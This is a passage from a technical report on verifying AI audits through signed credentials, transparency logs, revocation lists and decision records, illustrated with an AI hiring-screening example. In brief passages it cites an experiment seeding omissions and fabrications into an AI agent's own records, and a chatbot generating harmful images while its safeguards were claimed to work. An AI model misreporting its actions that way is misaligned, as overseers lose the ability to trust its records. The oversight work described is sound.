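In the running example, the developer's software produces the score and the employer applies the cut-off, perhaps in its own recruitment software. An enclave or a zero-knowledge proof on the developer's side can establish beyond reasonable doubt that the audited model gave an applicant 72. If the employer then rejects her because it now requires 75, the proof remains valid because it covers only the score.

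To close this gap, the protected program itself has to compare the score with the cut-off, then output "passed" or "rejected" together with the manifest's hash. The employer could still change the cut-off, but that would change the hash. The proof would not cover the recruiters' later decisions, so the applicant would have to rely on the employer's signed statement for those.

For most hiring tools, signed statements and a few resubmitted applications are probably enough for now. An employer that already rents confidential GPUs could add enclave reports at little extra cost. Zero-knowledge proofs make more sense where the model is small, or where the parties can't agree on hardware they all trust.

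## Recording every step of the process and withdrawing outdated credentials

A reader who knows which system is in use may still want to know how the employer approved it. Suppose the employer states on its website that it launched the screening system "in line with our responsible AI process". Outsiders can't check this unless they know what the process was, so the employer should publish the process before anyone begins it. The published version should name each step, the party that must sign it, its place in the order and the result that allows a release. A program can then check the signed records against the published steps.

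### Matching records to a published process

Software teams already have a format for recording each step of a process. in-toto's *Getting started* describes a "layout", a file that a project's owner writes and signs, listing the steps and who may carry out each one. Whoever carries out a step leaves a signed record of the files involved, so a program can confirm that the right party did the work and that each step started from the files the previous step produced.

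An employer can borrow this idea and add release conditions. In the running example, the entry for the red-team retest might look like this:

```json
{
  "step": "retest",
  "signer": "did:web:auditor.example",
  "after": "fix",
  "before": "approval",
  "systemTested": "Release produced by the fix step",
  "releaseCondition": "At least 100 new attempts, no successes"
}
```

The employer signs the whole process definition on 1 June and enters it in a transparency log, six weeks before the first test. The date matters because the lowest impact ratio turns out to be 0.78, and an employer that wrote its policy in August could have set the minimum at 0.75 just to pass. A reader may still find 0.75 too lenient, but can see that the employer chose it before knowing the result. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* also uses an early log entry, to stop the agency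 from changing its definition of a correct configuration afterwards.

| Step | Signed by | Release condition | Entered in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Employer | In the log before any test | 1 June |
| Fairness audit of 3.1 | Auditor | Lowest ratio at least 0.75 | 1 September, 09:00 |
| Red-team test of 3.1 | Auditor | Every finding has a severity grade | 5 August |
| Fix, creating 3.1.1 | Developer | Covers every high-severity finding | 18 August |
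| Retest of 3.1.1 | Auditor | At least 100 new attempts, no successes | **4 September** |
| Fairness check of 3.1.1 | Auditor | No decision in the fairness test changes | 1 September, 09:05 |
| Approval | Employer's head of recruitment | All earlier records are in the log | 1 September, 11:00 |
| Launch | Employer | Approval is in the log | 1 September, 12:00 |
| Monitoring | Employer | Ratio in real use at least 0.75 | 1 October, then monthly |

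The program finds a record for every step, and all the signatures are valid. But the retest record entered the log three days after the launch. The testers had finished on 20 August and told the employer by phone that the fix worked. They then forgot to sign the result until September. The head of recruitment approved the release based on the phone call.

The statement "the deployment followed its stated process" is therefore false, even though the retest went well. The employer could truthfully claim that it followed the process with one exception, and it should sign a record explaining the exception. The testers couldn't hide the delay by writing "20 August" on their record, because the log adds its own timestamp. A step should count as complete only when its record is in the log.

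The employer could have prevented the mistake with software that blocks a release until the records are in place. In an example from *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026), an AI agent needs signed statements from the automated tests, the code review and the security scan before it can release new code. Each statement carries an expiry time and the number of the request, so the agent can't reuse an old approval. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes similar software that can allow, block or quarantine a release. The employer could have quarantined version 3.1.1 until the retest record arrived, running it on copies of real applications without letting its scores affect anyone.

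The fix created a second problem because the fairness audit covered 3.1 and the employer launched 3.1.1. The process therefore includes a fairness check after the fix. The checking software doesn't have to repeat every check. *Atlas* (2025), a framework for tracking how developers build machine-learning systems, records which components it has verified and skips the cryptographic checks on those that haven't changed. The auditor still has to rerun the test applications, since a small change to the page reader could alter the system's decisions.

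A perfect match shows only that the employer did what it had promised. The head of recruitment could sign the approval without reading anything, and a process with a minimum ratio of 0.30 would match its records just as well.

### How a transparency log works

The Internet Engineering Task Force published the general design for SCITT, its system of signed statements and receipts, as RFC 9943 in June 2026. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, wrote it mainly for software, but they include audit reports among the documents that an issuer might register. Registration works like this:

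1. The auditor submits a signed statement.
2. The log service checks the signature and applies its registration policy, which sets the conditions for entry.
3. The service adds the statement to the log and returns a receipt.

A log for AI audits could have a policy of accepting statements only from accredited firms and requiring a hash of the audited release. The service that runs the log has to register the policy there too, so readers can see which rules applied on a given day. The service doesn't have to read the audit. The auditor can encrypt the statement or submit only a hash of it, so a red team can register its report without revealing the attacks.

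Signing or registering a statement doesn't make it true. The order of entries may also differ from the order in which people signed them, because an auditor can sign a statement one week and submit it the next.

The receipt has to prove that one entry is in the log without making the reader download the rest. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, describe the usual method, which they designed so that website owners could spot false certificates like DigiNotar's. The log hashes every entry, then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats this until a single hash, the root, covers the whole log:

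entry hash = H(0x00 ‖ entry)

pair hash = H(0x01 ‖ left hash ‖ right hash)

The different prefixes stop anyone from passing off a pair as an entry.

In a log of eight entries, a proof that entry 3 is present consists of the hash of entry 4, a hash covering entries 1 and 2, and a hash covering entries 5 to 8. The reader's software hashes entry 3 and combines the result with each of these in turn. If the final hash matches the root that the log service signed, the entry is in the log.

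Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries needs a proof of 20 hashes. At 32 bytes each, they take up 640 bytes, while downloading the hashes of all the entries would take about 34 megabytes. The receipt also includes the service's signature and a short header, and anyone with the service's public key can check the receipt offline.

### When a log shows people different histories

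If the log's operator wanted to help the developer, it could show the regulator a history that includes an audit with a ratio of 0.61 and show buyers a history without it. The operator has signed both roots, so a receipt from either history passes.

The regulator and a buyer can catch the operator by comparing roots. If both roots cover the same number of entries but differ, the two signatures prove that the operator cheated. If the buyer's root is older and covers fewer entries, the regulator can ask for a consistency proof, which shows that the shorter history is the beginning of the longer one. The operator can't produce this proof if the histories conflict. For a log of 1,048,576 entries, the proof contains at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes.

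The method fails if nobody compares roots. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling warn that a dishonest log can show its users inconsistent views, so users have to treat it as a trusted third party. Kamimura (2026), in *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT*, suggests that verifiers exchange the roots they have seen, issuers register with several logs, or someone copy the roots to a public ledger. Website owners have a good reason to watch certificate logs, since a false certificate can harm them directly. A company buying one hiring tool has much less reason to watch an audit log, so an accreditor or regulator would probably have to do it, and could publish the root it sees each day for everyone else to compare.

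Anyone relying on a receipt should also keep the signed statement. If a thief steals the service's signing key, RFC 9943 allows the service to roll the log back to a point before the theft and restart it with a new key. Honest auditors who registered statements after that point would have to submit them again.

### Audits that nobody registered

Suppose the developer had hired two other firms earlier in the year. The first found a lowest ratio of 0.61 and the second 0.70. The developer then adjusted the test population, hired the auditor in the example, got a lowest ratio of 0.78 and registered only that result. The log would be accurate and consistent, but it would mislead readers because it omits the two earlier results.

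*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) explains why better cryptography wouldn't help. The entries a company chooses to submit, along with their hashes and signatures, are the same whether or not it has left something out, so nothing computed from them can reveal an omission. The paper cites an experiment with 28 deliberate omissions and fabrications in the records of an AI agent. A hash chain over the log kept by the agent's own software caught none of them, while a log kept outside that software caught all 28.

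Birkholz and colleagues advise readers to reject any statement without a receipt from a log they trust. This would push the developer to register its 0.78 but wouldn't reveal the 0.61.

**Registering audits before they begin.** An auditor could enter a start record, with the system's version and the planned tests, before it begins work on the system. The log would then show two audits of the screening system with no results, and a buyer could ask what happened. Leading medical journals adopted a similar rule in 2005, when they stopped accepting clinical trials that had not been registered in advance. The developer could get around registration by calling the first two audits "consultancy" or by running the tests itself. A buyer can narrow this gap by having the developer promise in a contract that the log lists every outside fairness test from the past two years, so that hiding one would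 be a breach.

**Numbering engagements.** If an auditor numbers its jobs in sequence and the log contains 416 and 418, readers can ask about 417. In the example, though, the missing numbers would belong to two other firms, and nobody would connect them with the screening system. Having an accreditor number the audits of each system would work better. The 0.78 credential would then be labelled "audit 3", and a buyer would want to see audits 1 and 2.

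If the auditor has to enter results in the log itself, the developer can't withhold them. But the auditor depends on the developer for its fee and might agree to leave a result out. An accreditor could check for this by comparing the auditor's invoices with its log entries.

**Matching the counts.** Kamimura proposes a rule for AI systems that refuse harmful requests. The system logs every request before deciding what to do with it, then logs one outcome for each:

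attempts = denials + generations + errors

Kamimura's motive was an incident in January 2026 in which the Grok chatbot generated millions of harmful images while its provider maintained that its safeguards were working. Outsiders had no records with which to check. The same rule adapts easily to audits:

audits started = favourable + unfavourable + inconclusive + abandoned + still running

With three start records and one result, the counts don't match. But if the first two firms never registered a start, the log has one start and one result, and the counts match. They would also match if someone removed a start record together with its result, although an append-only log should expose the removal. Kamimura acknowledges both limits in the draft. As of its October 2026 revision, the draft had no known implementations outside Kamimura's organisation, which hadn't checked its demonstration software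 against the draft.

Numbering by an accreditor and registration by the auditor would together expose the developer in this example if all three firms were accredited and the accreditor checked their books. None of the four remedies would reveal a test the developer ran privately. For the highest levels of assurance, *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends checking how a company used its computing power, sampling its records at random and paying rewards to whistleblowers. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it.

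### Gaps in the monitoring records

Monitoring records can have gaps even when nobody cheats. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) points out that complete records are hardest to keep when a system is under stress, and that several published designs keep running when their logging fails. The paper's own design takes no action until it has written a record. In the running example, a logging fault would therefore halt the screening of applications, which an employer can tolerate for an afternoon. A hospital might not be able to tolerate a similar halt.

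Comparing two incomplete logs can give an estimate of what both missed. Suppose the screening software has records of 900 decisions in October, the employer's recruitment software has 880, and 792 appear in both. If the two programs lose records independently, the estimated total is:

900 × 880 / 792 = 1,000

The two logs together contain 988 different decisions, so about 12 are missing from both.

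*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) tested a method of this kind on AI agents whose logs lost records on their own. With two logs alone, the estimated range included the true number of actions in only 10 of 277 usable runs. When the researchers added a record of what the agents' actions had changed by the end, the range included the true number in 269 runs. They had planned 300 runs but set aside 23. If those 23 counted as failures, the result would not hold up by the study's own standard.

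In hiring, the employer's emails to applicants could serve as the end state. The method wouldn't help much with hidden audits, because a developer that wants to hide one will try to keep it off every list.

### Expiry, suspension and revocation

The example credential expires automatically on 31 August 2027. If something goes wrong sooner, the auditor needs a way to warn people who already have a copy. *Bitstring Status List v1.0* (Longley, Sporny and Steele, 2025) defines the standard method. The auditor can suspend a credential and later reinstate it, or revoke it permanently. A third status, refresh, indicates that an updated credential is available but leaves the old one valid.

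The auditor publishes a long row of zeros and ones in which each credential has a position. The example credential is at position 4127, and the value there is one if the auditor has revoked the credential and zero otherwise. The standard list has 131,072 positions of one bit each, so it takes up 16,384 bytes. A list that is nearly all zeros compresses well, and the one that Longley and colleagues illustrate shrinks to 135 bytes.

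A separate web page for each credential would be simpler, but the auditor could then see whenever someone checked on a particular client. If one list covers all the credentials, the auditor learns only that someone downloaded it. This offers little privacy if the auditor has issued just 40 credentials, so several firms might do better to share a list that their accreditor publishes. The standard allows the list and the credential to have different issuers. The accreditor could then also revoke a credential after the auditing firm had closed.

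The example credential has a status entry for revocation but none for suspension, which would leave the auditor with only the permanent option. It should have had both:

```json
"credentialStatus": [
  {
    "type": "BitstringStatusListEntry",
    "statusPurpose": "revocation",
    "statusListIndex": "4127",
    "statusListCredential": "https://auditor.example/status/3"
  },
  {
    "type": "BitstringStatusListEntry",
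    "statusPurpose": "suspension",
    "statusListIndex": "88213",
    "statusListCredential": "https://auditor.example/status/4"
  }
]
```

Each list is a signed credential with its own dates. The developer can send buyers a copy, but the copy, like that of an accreditor's credential, may be out of date. The auditor can limit this risk by making each list valid for only a day or so.

A rejected applicant, by contrast, needs to know the credential's status on the day of the decision in October. The standard lets an auditor answer queries about past dates but doesn't require it. An auditor that doesn't offer this could preserve the history by entering every new list in a transparency log.

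A one in the list also doesn't show what went wrong. The auditor may have found a serious error in the ratio or lost control of its signing key, in which case the audit could still be sound. Birkholz and colleagues recommend that an issuer register a new statement about the same subject when it learns of a change, and the auditor can give its reasons there. RFC 9943 doesn't cover how to notify people, so buyers have to keep checking or ask the auditor to write to them.

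### Which changes should trigger which response

The audit credential and the employer's approval need separate statuses. When the employer raises its cut-off from 70 to 75, it should suspend its own approval. The auditor's credential should stay valid, because the 0.78 figure is still correct for version 3.1 with a cut-off of 70, and revoking it would penalise every other employer that still uses 70.

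| Event | Response | Who should act |
|---|---|---|
| The end date passes | The credential expires | Nobody needs to |
| The developer corrects a typo in the prompt | Refresh, after the auditor confirms that test decisions haven't changed | Auditor |
| The developer releases a new model | The approval doesn't extend to it until it has been through every step | Employer, after notice from the developer |
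| The employer changes the cut-off | Suspend the approval | Employer, or a regulator if it refuses |
| The ratio in real use falls below 0.75 | Suspend the approval and investigate | Employer |
| Someone reports an attack that the red team missed | Suspend the red-team credential, then revoke it if the finding was wrong | Auditor |
| The developer gave the auditor altered data | Revoke the credential | Auditor, or its accreditor |
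| A thief steals the auditor's key | Revoke every credential signed with it and reissue the genuine ones | Auditor |

These are suggestions, because the field hasn't agreed on what should count as a significant change. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes this and recommends that each certificate define in advance which changes would require a new assessment, that developers warn auditors of planned changes, and that auditors avoid overreacting to small ones.

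The monitoring rule could lead an employer to overreact to chance variation. Suppose 200 people from each group apply every month and the true ratio is still 0.825. The measured ratio would fall below 0.75 by chance in about 24% of months, so an employer that suspended the system after any bad month would probably do so within the first six months. Measuring the ratio over six months of decisions cuts the false-alarm rate to about 4%, but a real problem then takes longer to detect. Detecting a change in the cut-off requires no statistics, and the employer's software can suspend the approval as soon as someone enters the new number.

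Who may suspend or revoke a credential matters as much as what triggers the decision. An auditor that revokes a client's credential may lose the client and will have to admit that its work is out of date. But if anyone could force a suspension by complaining, a competitor could do so to take the system off the market. A reasonable compromise is to let the auditor suspend a credential immediately on credible evidence, then give it 30 days to lift the suspension or revoke the credential. If it does neither, the accreditor would decide.

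### The AI Deployment Authorisation proposal

The pieces described so far come from separate projects. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) combines many of them in a single design. It would give each deployment of an AI system a machine-readable licence to operate in a particular country for a particular purpose.

The applicant first assembles an evidence bundle, which might contain data records, red-team findings and monitoring plans, each with a hash and timestamp. Software checks that every required type of evidence is there. The AI system is then scored from 0 to 100 on Risk, Alignment, Externality (harm to third parties), Control and Auditability. If the scores meet the thresholds for that country and purpose, the authority issues a signed certificate with an expiry date, any conditions and a hash of the full audit package. The authority can suspend or revoke the certificate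 after a serious incident, a change beyond the approved scope or a change in the thresholds, or if evidence turns out to be wrong. It publishes these decisions in a transparency log.

Saparning is right to license the deployment instead of the model. Its definition of a deployment includes the people overseeing the system and the context of its use, so a license could cover an employer's cut-off and its recruiters' role, which a certificate for the model would not cover.

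The scoring rule has a basic error. The proposal approves a system only if its lowest score is high enough:

min(Risk, Alignment, Externality, Control, Auditability) ≥ threshold

But it defines Risk as the expected probability and severity of harm, and Externality as the size of the effects on third parties. With a threshold of 70, a harmless system that scores 5 for Risk and Externality and 95 on the other three would fail, while a dangerous system that scores 95 on all five would pass. Reversing the two scales would easily fix this, but a trial on even one real system would probably have exposed the problem.

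Saparning also overstates what hashes can do when it claims that a mismatch would expose a fake audit. A mismatch would expose an audit that someone altered after recording the hash, but a fraudster who invents an audit can hash that, and the hashes will match. The evidence check is similarly weak because it confirms only that the bundle contains a fairness audit, so the developer in the earlier example could include the 0.78 and leave out the 0.61.

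The proposal gives no method for producing the scores, which is much of the difficult work. The externality score alone covers discrimination, lost jobs and geopolitical effects. An assessor would have to combine an impact ratio of 0.78 with an estimate of how many recruiters the system might replace, then put a confidence interval around the result. Two competent assessors could easily give the same system scores of 40 and 80.

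Saparning expects insurers to enforce the scheme first, in 2026 and 2027, by refusing to cover uncertified systems in hospitals, ports, power grids and similar settings. Regulators would write it into law from 2027, and international bodies would follow from 2029. Insurers have an interest in good evidence about risk, but the proposal lets insurers, regulators and infrastructure operators each end an authorisation and doesn't explain what happens when they disagree. The scheme would also automatically withdraw a system's permission to operate once it no longer met the requirements. If this happened to the screening system, people would have to read applications by hand for a few days, but a hospital might lose, in the middle of a shift, a tool that its staff depend on.

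Saparning reports no implementation, trial or data. Nobody has shown that the scores predict harm, that insurers would use them or that developers couldn't game them. A simple first test would be to give five assessors the same evidence bundle and see whether they reach the same decision.

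## Checking a credential step by step

A retailer is thinking of buying the screening system to hire warehouse staff. On 10 November, the developer sends the retailer a fairness-audit credential, the full audit report and access to a trial copy of the system. The retailer's checking software shows a green tick within a second, but the tick may mean only that the credential's signature is valid.

Sporny and colleagues require checking software only to confirm that the proof protects the credential and that the credential has the standard structure, then return true or false. They call these checks the "bare minimum". Checking dates, status, schema and suitability for the purpose belongs to a separate stage, validation, for which the standard sets no conformance rules. Two programs could therefore both conform to the standard even if one accepts an expired credential and the other rejects it.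 W3C's *Threat Model for Decentralized Credentials* (2026), a draft guide to what can go wrong, defines verification more broadly and includes whether the credential is current. A supplier that advertises "verified" credentials could be using either definition.

### Ten checks in order

| Check | What the retailer's software fetches | What a failure means | What a pass leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
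| Structure | The schema and definitions, preferably from stored copies | A compulsory field is missing or malformed | Whether the entries are true |
| Signing key | The auditor's key file, plus a second source if the auditor is new to the retailer | The auditor doesn't list this key | Whether a thief has the private key |
| Signature | Nothing more | Someone changed the credential or signed it with a different key | Whether the audit was careful |
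| Dates | The current time | The credential has expired or isn't valid yet | Whether the system has changed since the tests |
| Status | The revocation and suspension lists | The auditor has revoked the credential | Problems the auditor hasn't heard about |
| Authority | The accreditor's credential for the auditor | The accreditor doesn't recognise the auditor for fairness audits | Whether the auditor did good work this time |
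| Linked evidence | The report and the encrypted test records | A file differs from the one the auditor hashed | What the encrypted records contain |
| System in use | A signed manifest for the retailer's copy | The auditor examined a different system | Any later changes |
| Process | The published release process, its records and their log receipts | A step is missing or late | Audits that nobody registered |
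| Purpose | Nothing; a person reads the scope and findings | The audit doesn't answer the retailer's question | Everything the auditor didn't test |

The software should check the signature before it follows links to status lists and evidence. Anyone can write a credential, and a forged one could send the retailer's software to addresses the forger controls. The W3C standard lets programs run the two checks it defines in either order, provided they return errors for the same invalid credentials.

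An expired credential can still matter in a dispute over an earlier decision, so the retailer needs to tell the software which date to check.

### Why the answer needs a third option

The retailer should reject the credential if any check fails and accept it only if all ten pass. If no check fails but the software can't complete one or more of them, the result is "cannot determine".

The procedure for checking electronic signatures from ETSI, a European standards body, already has three possible outcomes: TOTAL-PASSED, TOTAL-FAILED and INDETERMINATE. An EU regulation lists a 2024 version of this procedure among the references for approved signature-checking services. The software must give a reason for an INDETERMINATE result, and it may try again if more information could produce a definite result.

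For example, the auditor might have revoked its signing key after a theft. ETSI's procedure returns TOTAL-FAILED if there is proof that the signature came after the revocation, and INDETERMINATE if nothing shows which came first. A log receipt for the auditor's credential from before the theft would show that the credential is genuine.

Some signed certificates from VSL, the Dutch national measurement institute, open with a warning (VSL, 2026). The reader's software couldn't check whether the signer's identity had been revoked, because VSL began including the information for later checks only on 18 January 2024. The warning doesn't necessarily mean that anyone has changed the file, and VSL guarantees that certificates showing it are originals. But without the check, a reader may not detect a forgery made with a stolen key.

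If the software can show only a green tick or a red cross, it has to guess in cases like these. Suppose the retailer checks 1,000 suppliers' credentials, auditors have revoked ten of them, and the status services fail to answer for a random 100. On average, one of those 100 will be a revoked credential. If the software shows a tick when it gets no answer, it will approve the revoked credential. If it shows a cross, it will mark 109 credentials, of which 99 are good, and staff will soon learn to ignore the crosses. The failures may not be random either, since a developer with a revoked credential has a reason to knock the status service offline.

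### Four credentials with one defect each

All four credentials below have valid signatures, so a program that ran only the checks W3C requires would pass them all.

**An edited report.** The retailer's copy of the report is missing a sentence in which the auditor admitted that it had only the developer's word for which version it was testing. The signature still passes because it covers the credential, which hasn't changed. Sporny and colleagues warn that linked files have no protection by default, but this auditor put a hash of the report in the credential, and the retailer's copy doesn't match it. The retailer should reject the report and ask the auditor for the original. It shouldn't accuse the developer of tampering yet, because re-saving a PDF can also change its hash.

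**An auditor accredited only for information security.** The accreditor is on the retailer's list and its credential for the auditor is genuine, but that credential covers only security audits. The retailer requires accreditation for fairness testing, so it rejects the fairness credential, even though the reported ratio may be correct. ETSI's procedure would return INDETERMINATE if a signer's certificate didn't meet the reader's own conditions, and would leave the decision to the reader. Here the retailer wrote the condition, so it can decide at once. If no accreditor yet covers fairness testing, this condition would exclude every auditor, and the retailer could instead keep a list of firms whose fairness work it has examined.

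**A changed system manifest.** The auditor tested a model with 8-bit weights, but the manifest for the trial copy lists 4-bit weights. The developer has compressed the model, which could change decisions near the cut-off, so the retailer rejects the credential for this copy. The credential is still accurate for the 8-bit system. The retailer can ask for that version or have the auditor rerun the test applications on the 4-bit one.

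**A suspended status.** On 6 November, the auditor suspended the credential after someone reported errors in the data on applicants' groups. Every other check passes. The audit may turn out to be sound, so the software should return a result like this:

```json
{
  "checkedAt": "2026-11-10T14:20:00Z",
  "software": "credential-checker 4.1",
  "rules": "retailer-hiring-v2",
  "purpose": "Buy for warehouse hiring",
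  "outcome": "cannot determine",
  "reason": "SUSPENDED",
  "checkAgain": "2026-12-06",
  "checksSkipped": []
}
```

If the auditor has 30 days to lift the suspension or revoke the credential, the retailer should have an answer by 6 December. Until then, it shouldn't rely on the audit. A plain "reject" would also keep the retailer from relying on it, but the retailer might then drop a good supplier over an error that the auditor corrects a week later.

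### A valid credential from too narrow an audit

A fifth credential passes all nine technical checks. Its auditor took 1,000 old applications and submitted each one twice, once under a man's name and once under a woman's. The decision never changed. The auditor reported this accurately, and its accreditation covers fairness testing.

The retailer wants to know whether the system selects women and men at similar rates. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply, and 400 of the women and 100 of the men have taken a career break. The system selects 40% of applicants without a break and 10% of applicants with one.

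| | Selected without a break | Selected with a break | Total selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 240 of 600 | 40 of 400 | 280 of 1,000 (28%) |
| Men | 360 of 900 | 10 of 100 | 370 of 1,000 (37%) |

The impact ratio is 28/37, or about 0.76. The name test can't detect this disparity, because the career break stays in the application when the name changes. The retailer should therefore reject the credential for its own purpose, although it is good evidence that names don't affect the system's results.

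The retailer could have its software reject any fairness credential that lacks an impact ratio for men and women. That would catch this case but not an audit that left out age or disability. Before opening the credential, someone at the retailer has to write down what the company needs to know, and after opening it, they have to look for the answer in the findings. Otherwise they can easily accept a reassuring result that doesn't answer the original question.

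The first threat in W3C's list is a similar mistake, in which a verifier treats a successful cryptographic check as evidence that the claims are true. The fifth credential shows that even true claims may not be enough.

### Software that skips checks

A program can skip a check it supports because whoever installed it left the check switched off. Staff may also relax the rules for a familiar auditor, which W3C lists as a separate threat. If the retailer stops checking the status of credentials from a firm it has used for years, it will not notice when the firm revokes one.

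Sporny and colleagues require signature-checking code to return only the information that the signature protects. A program that displays figures from the original file instead could show unsigned text beside a tick for a valid signature, a fault that is hard to see on the screen.

The retailer can test for such faults by giving the software credentials with known defects, including the four above. Sokolov (2026), in *Who Assures the Verifier?*, applies this idea to the European Digital Identity Wallet, an app for keeping and showing official digital documents. EU rules provide for certifying the wallet, but this doesn't show that the bank or shop receiving a document checked it properly, or that it used the information only as the customer had approved.

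Sokolov compared the current legal and technical rules, then listed 17 reasons for refusing a transaction in a fixed order. If a transaction breaks several rules, the software reports the first reason that applies. For example, it refuses a company whose registration has been suspended before checking any signatures. The fixed order lets people compare two programs by their reasons as well as their verdicts.

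He then created 36 artificial transactions, six valid and 30 invalid, and wrote three programs in different languages to judge them. All 108 runs produced the expected verdict and reason. This shows that different programs can apply the rules consistently, but not that any real product works. The programs received facts such as whether the issuer's signature was valid as input, so they never checked a real signature. Sokolov also wrote the rules, the test cases and all three programs, so they could share the same mistake.

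He read the public code of three verifiers: the European Commission's reference version, Multipaz and walt.id. All three contained substantial checks, though some of walt.id's checks on whom to trust depended on how the operator had configured them. He found no single record in any of the three that linked the organisation's registration, the exact software and rules, the verdict and the later use of the data. He didn't run the programs or examine live services, so a company could be keeping such records privately. He also planned to survey 26 experts about his proposal, but had not begun when he wrote the August 2026 manuscript.

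He proposes a receipt for each check, containing a hash of the input, the versions of the software and rules, the verdict and the reason. A regulator could use it to rerun the check and see whether the result was the same. The retailer could keep similar receipts for audit credentials, and the JSON result above lacks only the input hash.

A receipt doesn't ensure that anyone acts on the verdict. The software can correctly return "reject" and the purchasing manager can still sign the contract. Three of Sokolov's 17 rules cover this last stage, when an organisation uses the information it has checked. Under these rules, a transaction is refused if, for example, the organisation then uses more data than the customer approved. He presents these three as research proposals, not as existing EU requirements.

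### Checking on the developer's own page

Many buyers will never install checking software. They might instead scan a QR code on the cover of the developer's report, which opens a page headed "Verify this audit" with a tick beside the auditor's name. If the developer runs that page, it can show a tick for anything, including a revoked credential or one that doesn't exist. It could also run every check correctly on the real credential and then display a more flattering ratio than the one in the credential.

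Sporny and colleagues warn that a website serving both holders and verifiers can't always act in the interests of both, and advise it to make clear whose interests come first. The retailer should upload the credential to software it runs itself, or to a service run by a regulator or accreditor. Checking on the auditor's own page is better than checking on the developer's, but an auditor that has made an embarrassing mistake also has a reason to keep marking the credential as valid.

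### When the status service doesn't answer

W3C recommends that software stop or limit a transaction when it can't complete a required check, and acknowledges that this can deny people a service. For the retailer, stopping delays a purchase, which does little harm. An employer that already screens applications with the system could reasonably keep using it for an afternoon while the auditor's server is down, as long as someone sets a deadline for switching to manual screening.

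A saved copy of the status list will often let the retailer keep checking credentials when the status service fails briefly, but once the copy expires the software has to return "cannot determine". Another option in W3C's guide is a status assertion, a signed statement of the credential's current status that the issuer gives to the holder. If the developer sent one with the credential, the retailer wouldn't have to contact the status service, but it would still have to decide how old a statement to accept.

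### Queries that reveal who is checking

If the retailer fetches the evidence for the screening system from the auditor's website, the auditor can probably tell from the request's internet address that the retailer is considering a purchase, and might tell the developer, its client. Such a leak would be worse for a regulator, because a developer that learned of an investigation early could change its records.

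W3C's guide covers credentials about people, so its privacy advice mostly protects the holder. It recommends avoiding checks that contact the issuer, because the issuer could use them to track where someone shows an identity document. With an audit credential, the verifier usually needs the privacy, but the same measures work. The developer can supply both the evidence file and the accreditor's credential, and the retailer can check the file against its hash.

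Sporny and colleagues also mention Oblivious HTTP, which sends requests through a relay. The relay can identify the sender but can't read the request, and it passes the request to the auditor's server without revealing who sent it. This works only if the relay's operator and the auditor don't share information. For status checks, the retailer can more simply download the auditor's lists every night, whether or not it has a credential to check, so that the timing of a request reveals nothing about a purchase.

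## Contesting a decision or an audit with the evidence

On 14 October, the employer turned down an applicant for a warehouse job. The screening system had scored her 72, and the employer had raised its cut-off from 70 to 75 in September. She could complain that the decision about her was wrong, that the employer ignored its own process, or that the audit was unsound. Each complaint needs different evidence, and she has very little of it.

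| Complaint | Evidence that would support it | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| The decision about her was wrong | Her application, the text the system read, her score, the cut-off, any recruiter's notes | She has her application; the employer and developer have the rest |
| The employer didn't follow its process | The published process, the signed record of each step, log receipts, monthly selection figures | Anyone can read the public log; the employer has the selection figures |
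| The audit was unsound | The sample and how the auditor drew it, the test code, the auditor's notes, whatever the developer supplied | The auditor and the developer |

She could win on one of these and lose on the others. A system that treats groups equally can still misread one person's employment dates, and an employer can follow every step of a bad process. Even if the audit was careless, a careful one might have produced the same ratio.

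### What a decision record contains

A decision record is a signed record that ties one decision about one person to the version of the system that produced it. The employer's software could create this one at the moment of rejection and send the applicant a copy, with the signature left out here:

```json
{
  "decision": "urn:uuid:b2d90c47-51e8-4f6a-a3c9-08d71e6f25ab",
  "decidedAt": "2026-10-14T10:32:07Z",
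  "applicationFile": "sha256:5e81d3...",
  "textGivenToModel": "sha256:c09f72...",
  "systemManifest": "sha256:d417ba...",
  "score": 72,
  "scoreNeeded": 75,
  "outcome": "Rejected",
  "recruiterReview": "None",
  "auditCredentials": [
    "urn:uuid:6f1c2a9e-3b57-4d80-9c14-7a2e5d0b8f63"
  ]
}
```

The applicant can hash the file she sent and compare the result with `applicationFile`. If they match, the record concerns her application. The next hash covers the text the software extracted from her file. She can ask the employer for that text, check it against the hash and see whether the software lost her second page.

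The `systemManifest` hash identifies the exact system, including the cut-off. It doesn't match the manifest in the fairness credential, because the auditor tested a cut-off of 70. She can therefore show, without any statistics, that the employer can't use that credential to defend this decision and that she would have passed at a cut-off of 70.

The employer writes the record, so it could enter "None" or "Reviewed by a recruiter" whether or not that was true. It could also wait for a complaint and then write a record that supports its case. Entering a salted hash of each record in a transparency log on the day of the decision would prevent the employer from writing or changing the record later, but not from entering false information that day.

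The employer also has to keep the records long enough. An applicant in the United States often has 300 days to file a federal discrimination charge, so a record that the employer deletes after 90 days may be gone before she finds a lawyer.

### A design for contestable grant decisions

The April 2026 paper *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* proposes a similar record for research funding. The agency in its scenario wants to keep its model and scoring rubric secret, because applicants who knew them could tailor their proposals to the model instead of doing better science. But a rejected applicant needs some assurance that the agency used the approved model and didn't alter her proposal.

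The agency's software would build the record in five steps:

1. It hashes the applicant's original file.
2. It strips out metadata, hidden text and invisible characters, hashes the cleaned text, and lists anything suspicious in a separate report.
3. Inside a trusted execution environment, it joins the cleaned text to the secret prompt and rubric, hashes the combination and runs the model.
4. It hashes the model's output, which includes scores, written reasons and an estimate of uncertainty.
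5. It adds a timestamp from an outside authority and the processor's report on the loaded software, then signs the whole bundle with a key that exists only for that session.

Anyone with the bundle, the agency's published list of approved hashes and the chip maker's certificates can confirm that the agency used the approved model, rubric and prompt. For this proposal, they can also check that nobody has changed the output since the model produced it, that the original file matches the one in the agency's submission system, and that the timestamp comes from a trusted authority and is earlier than the dispute.

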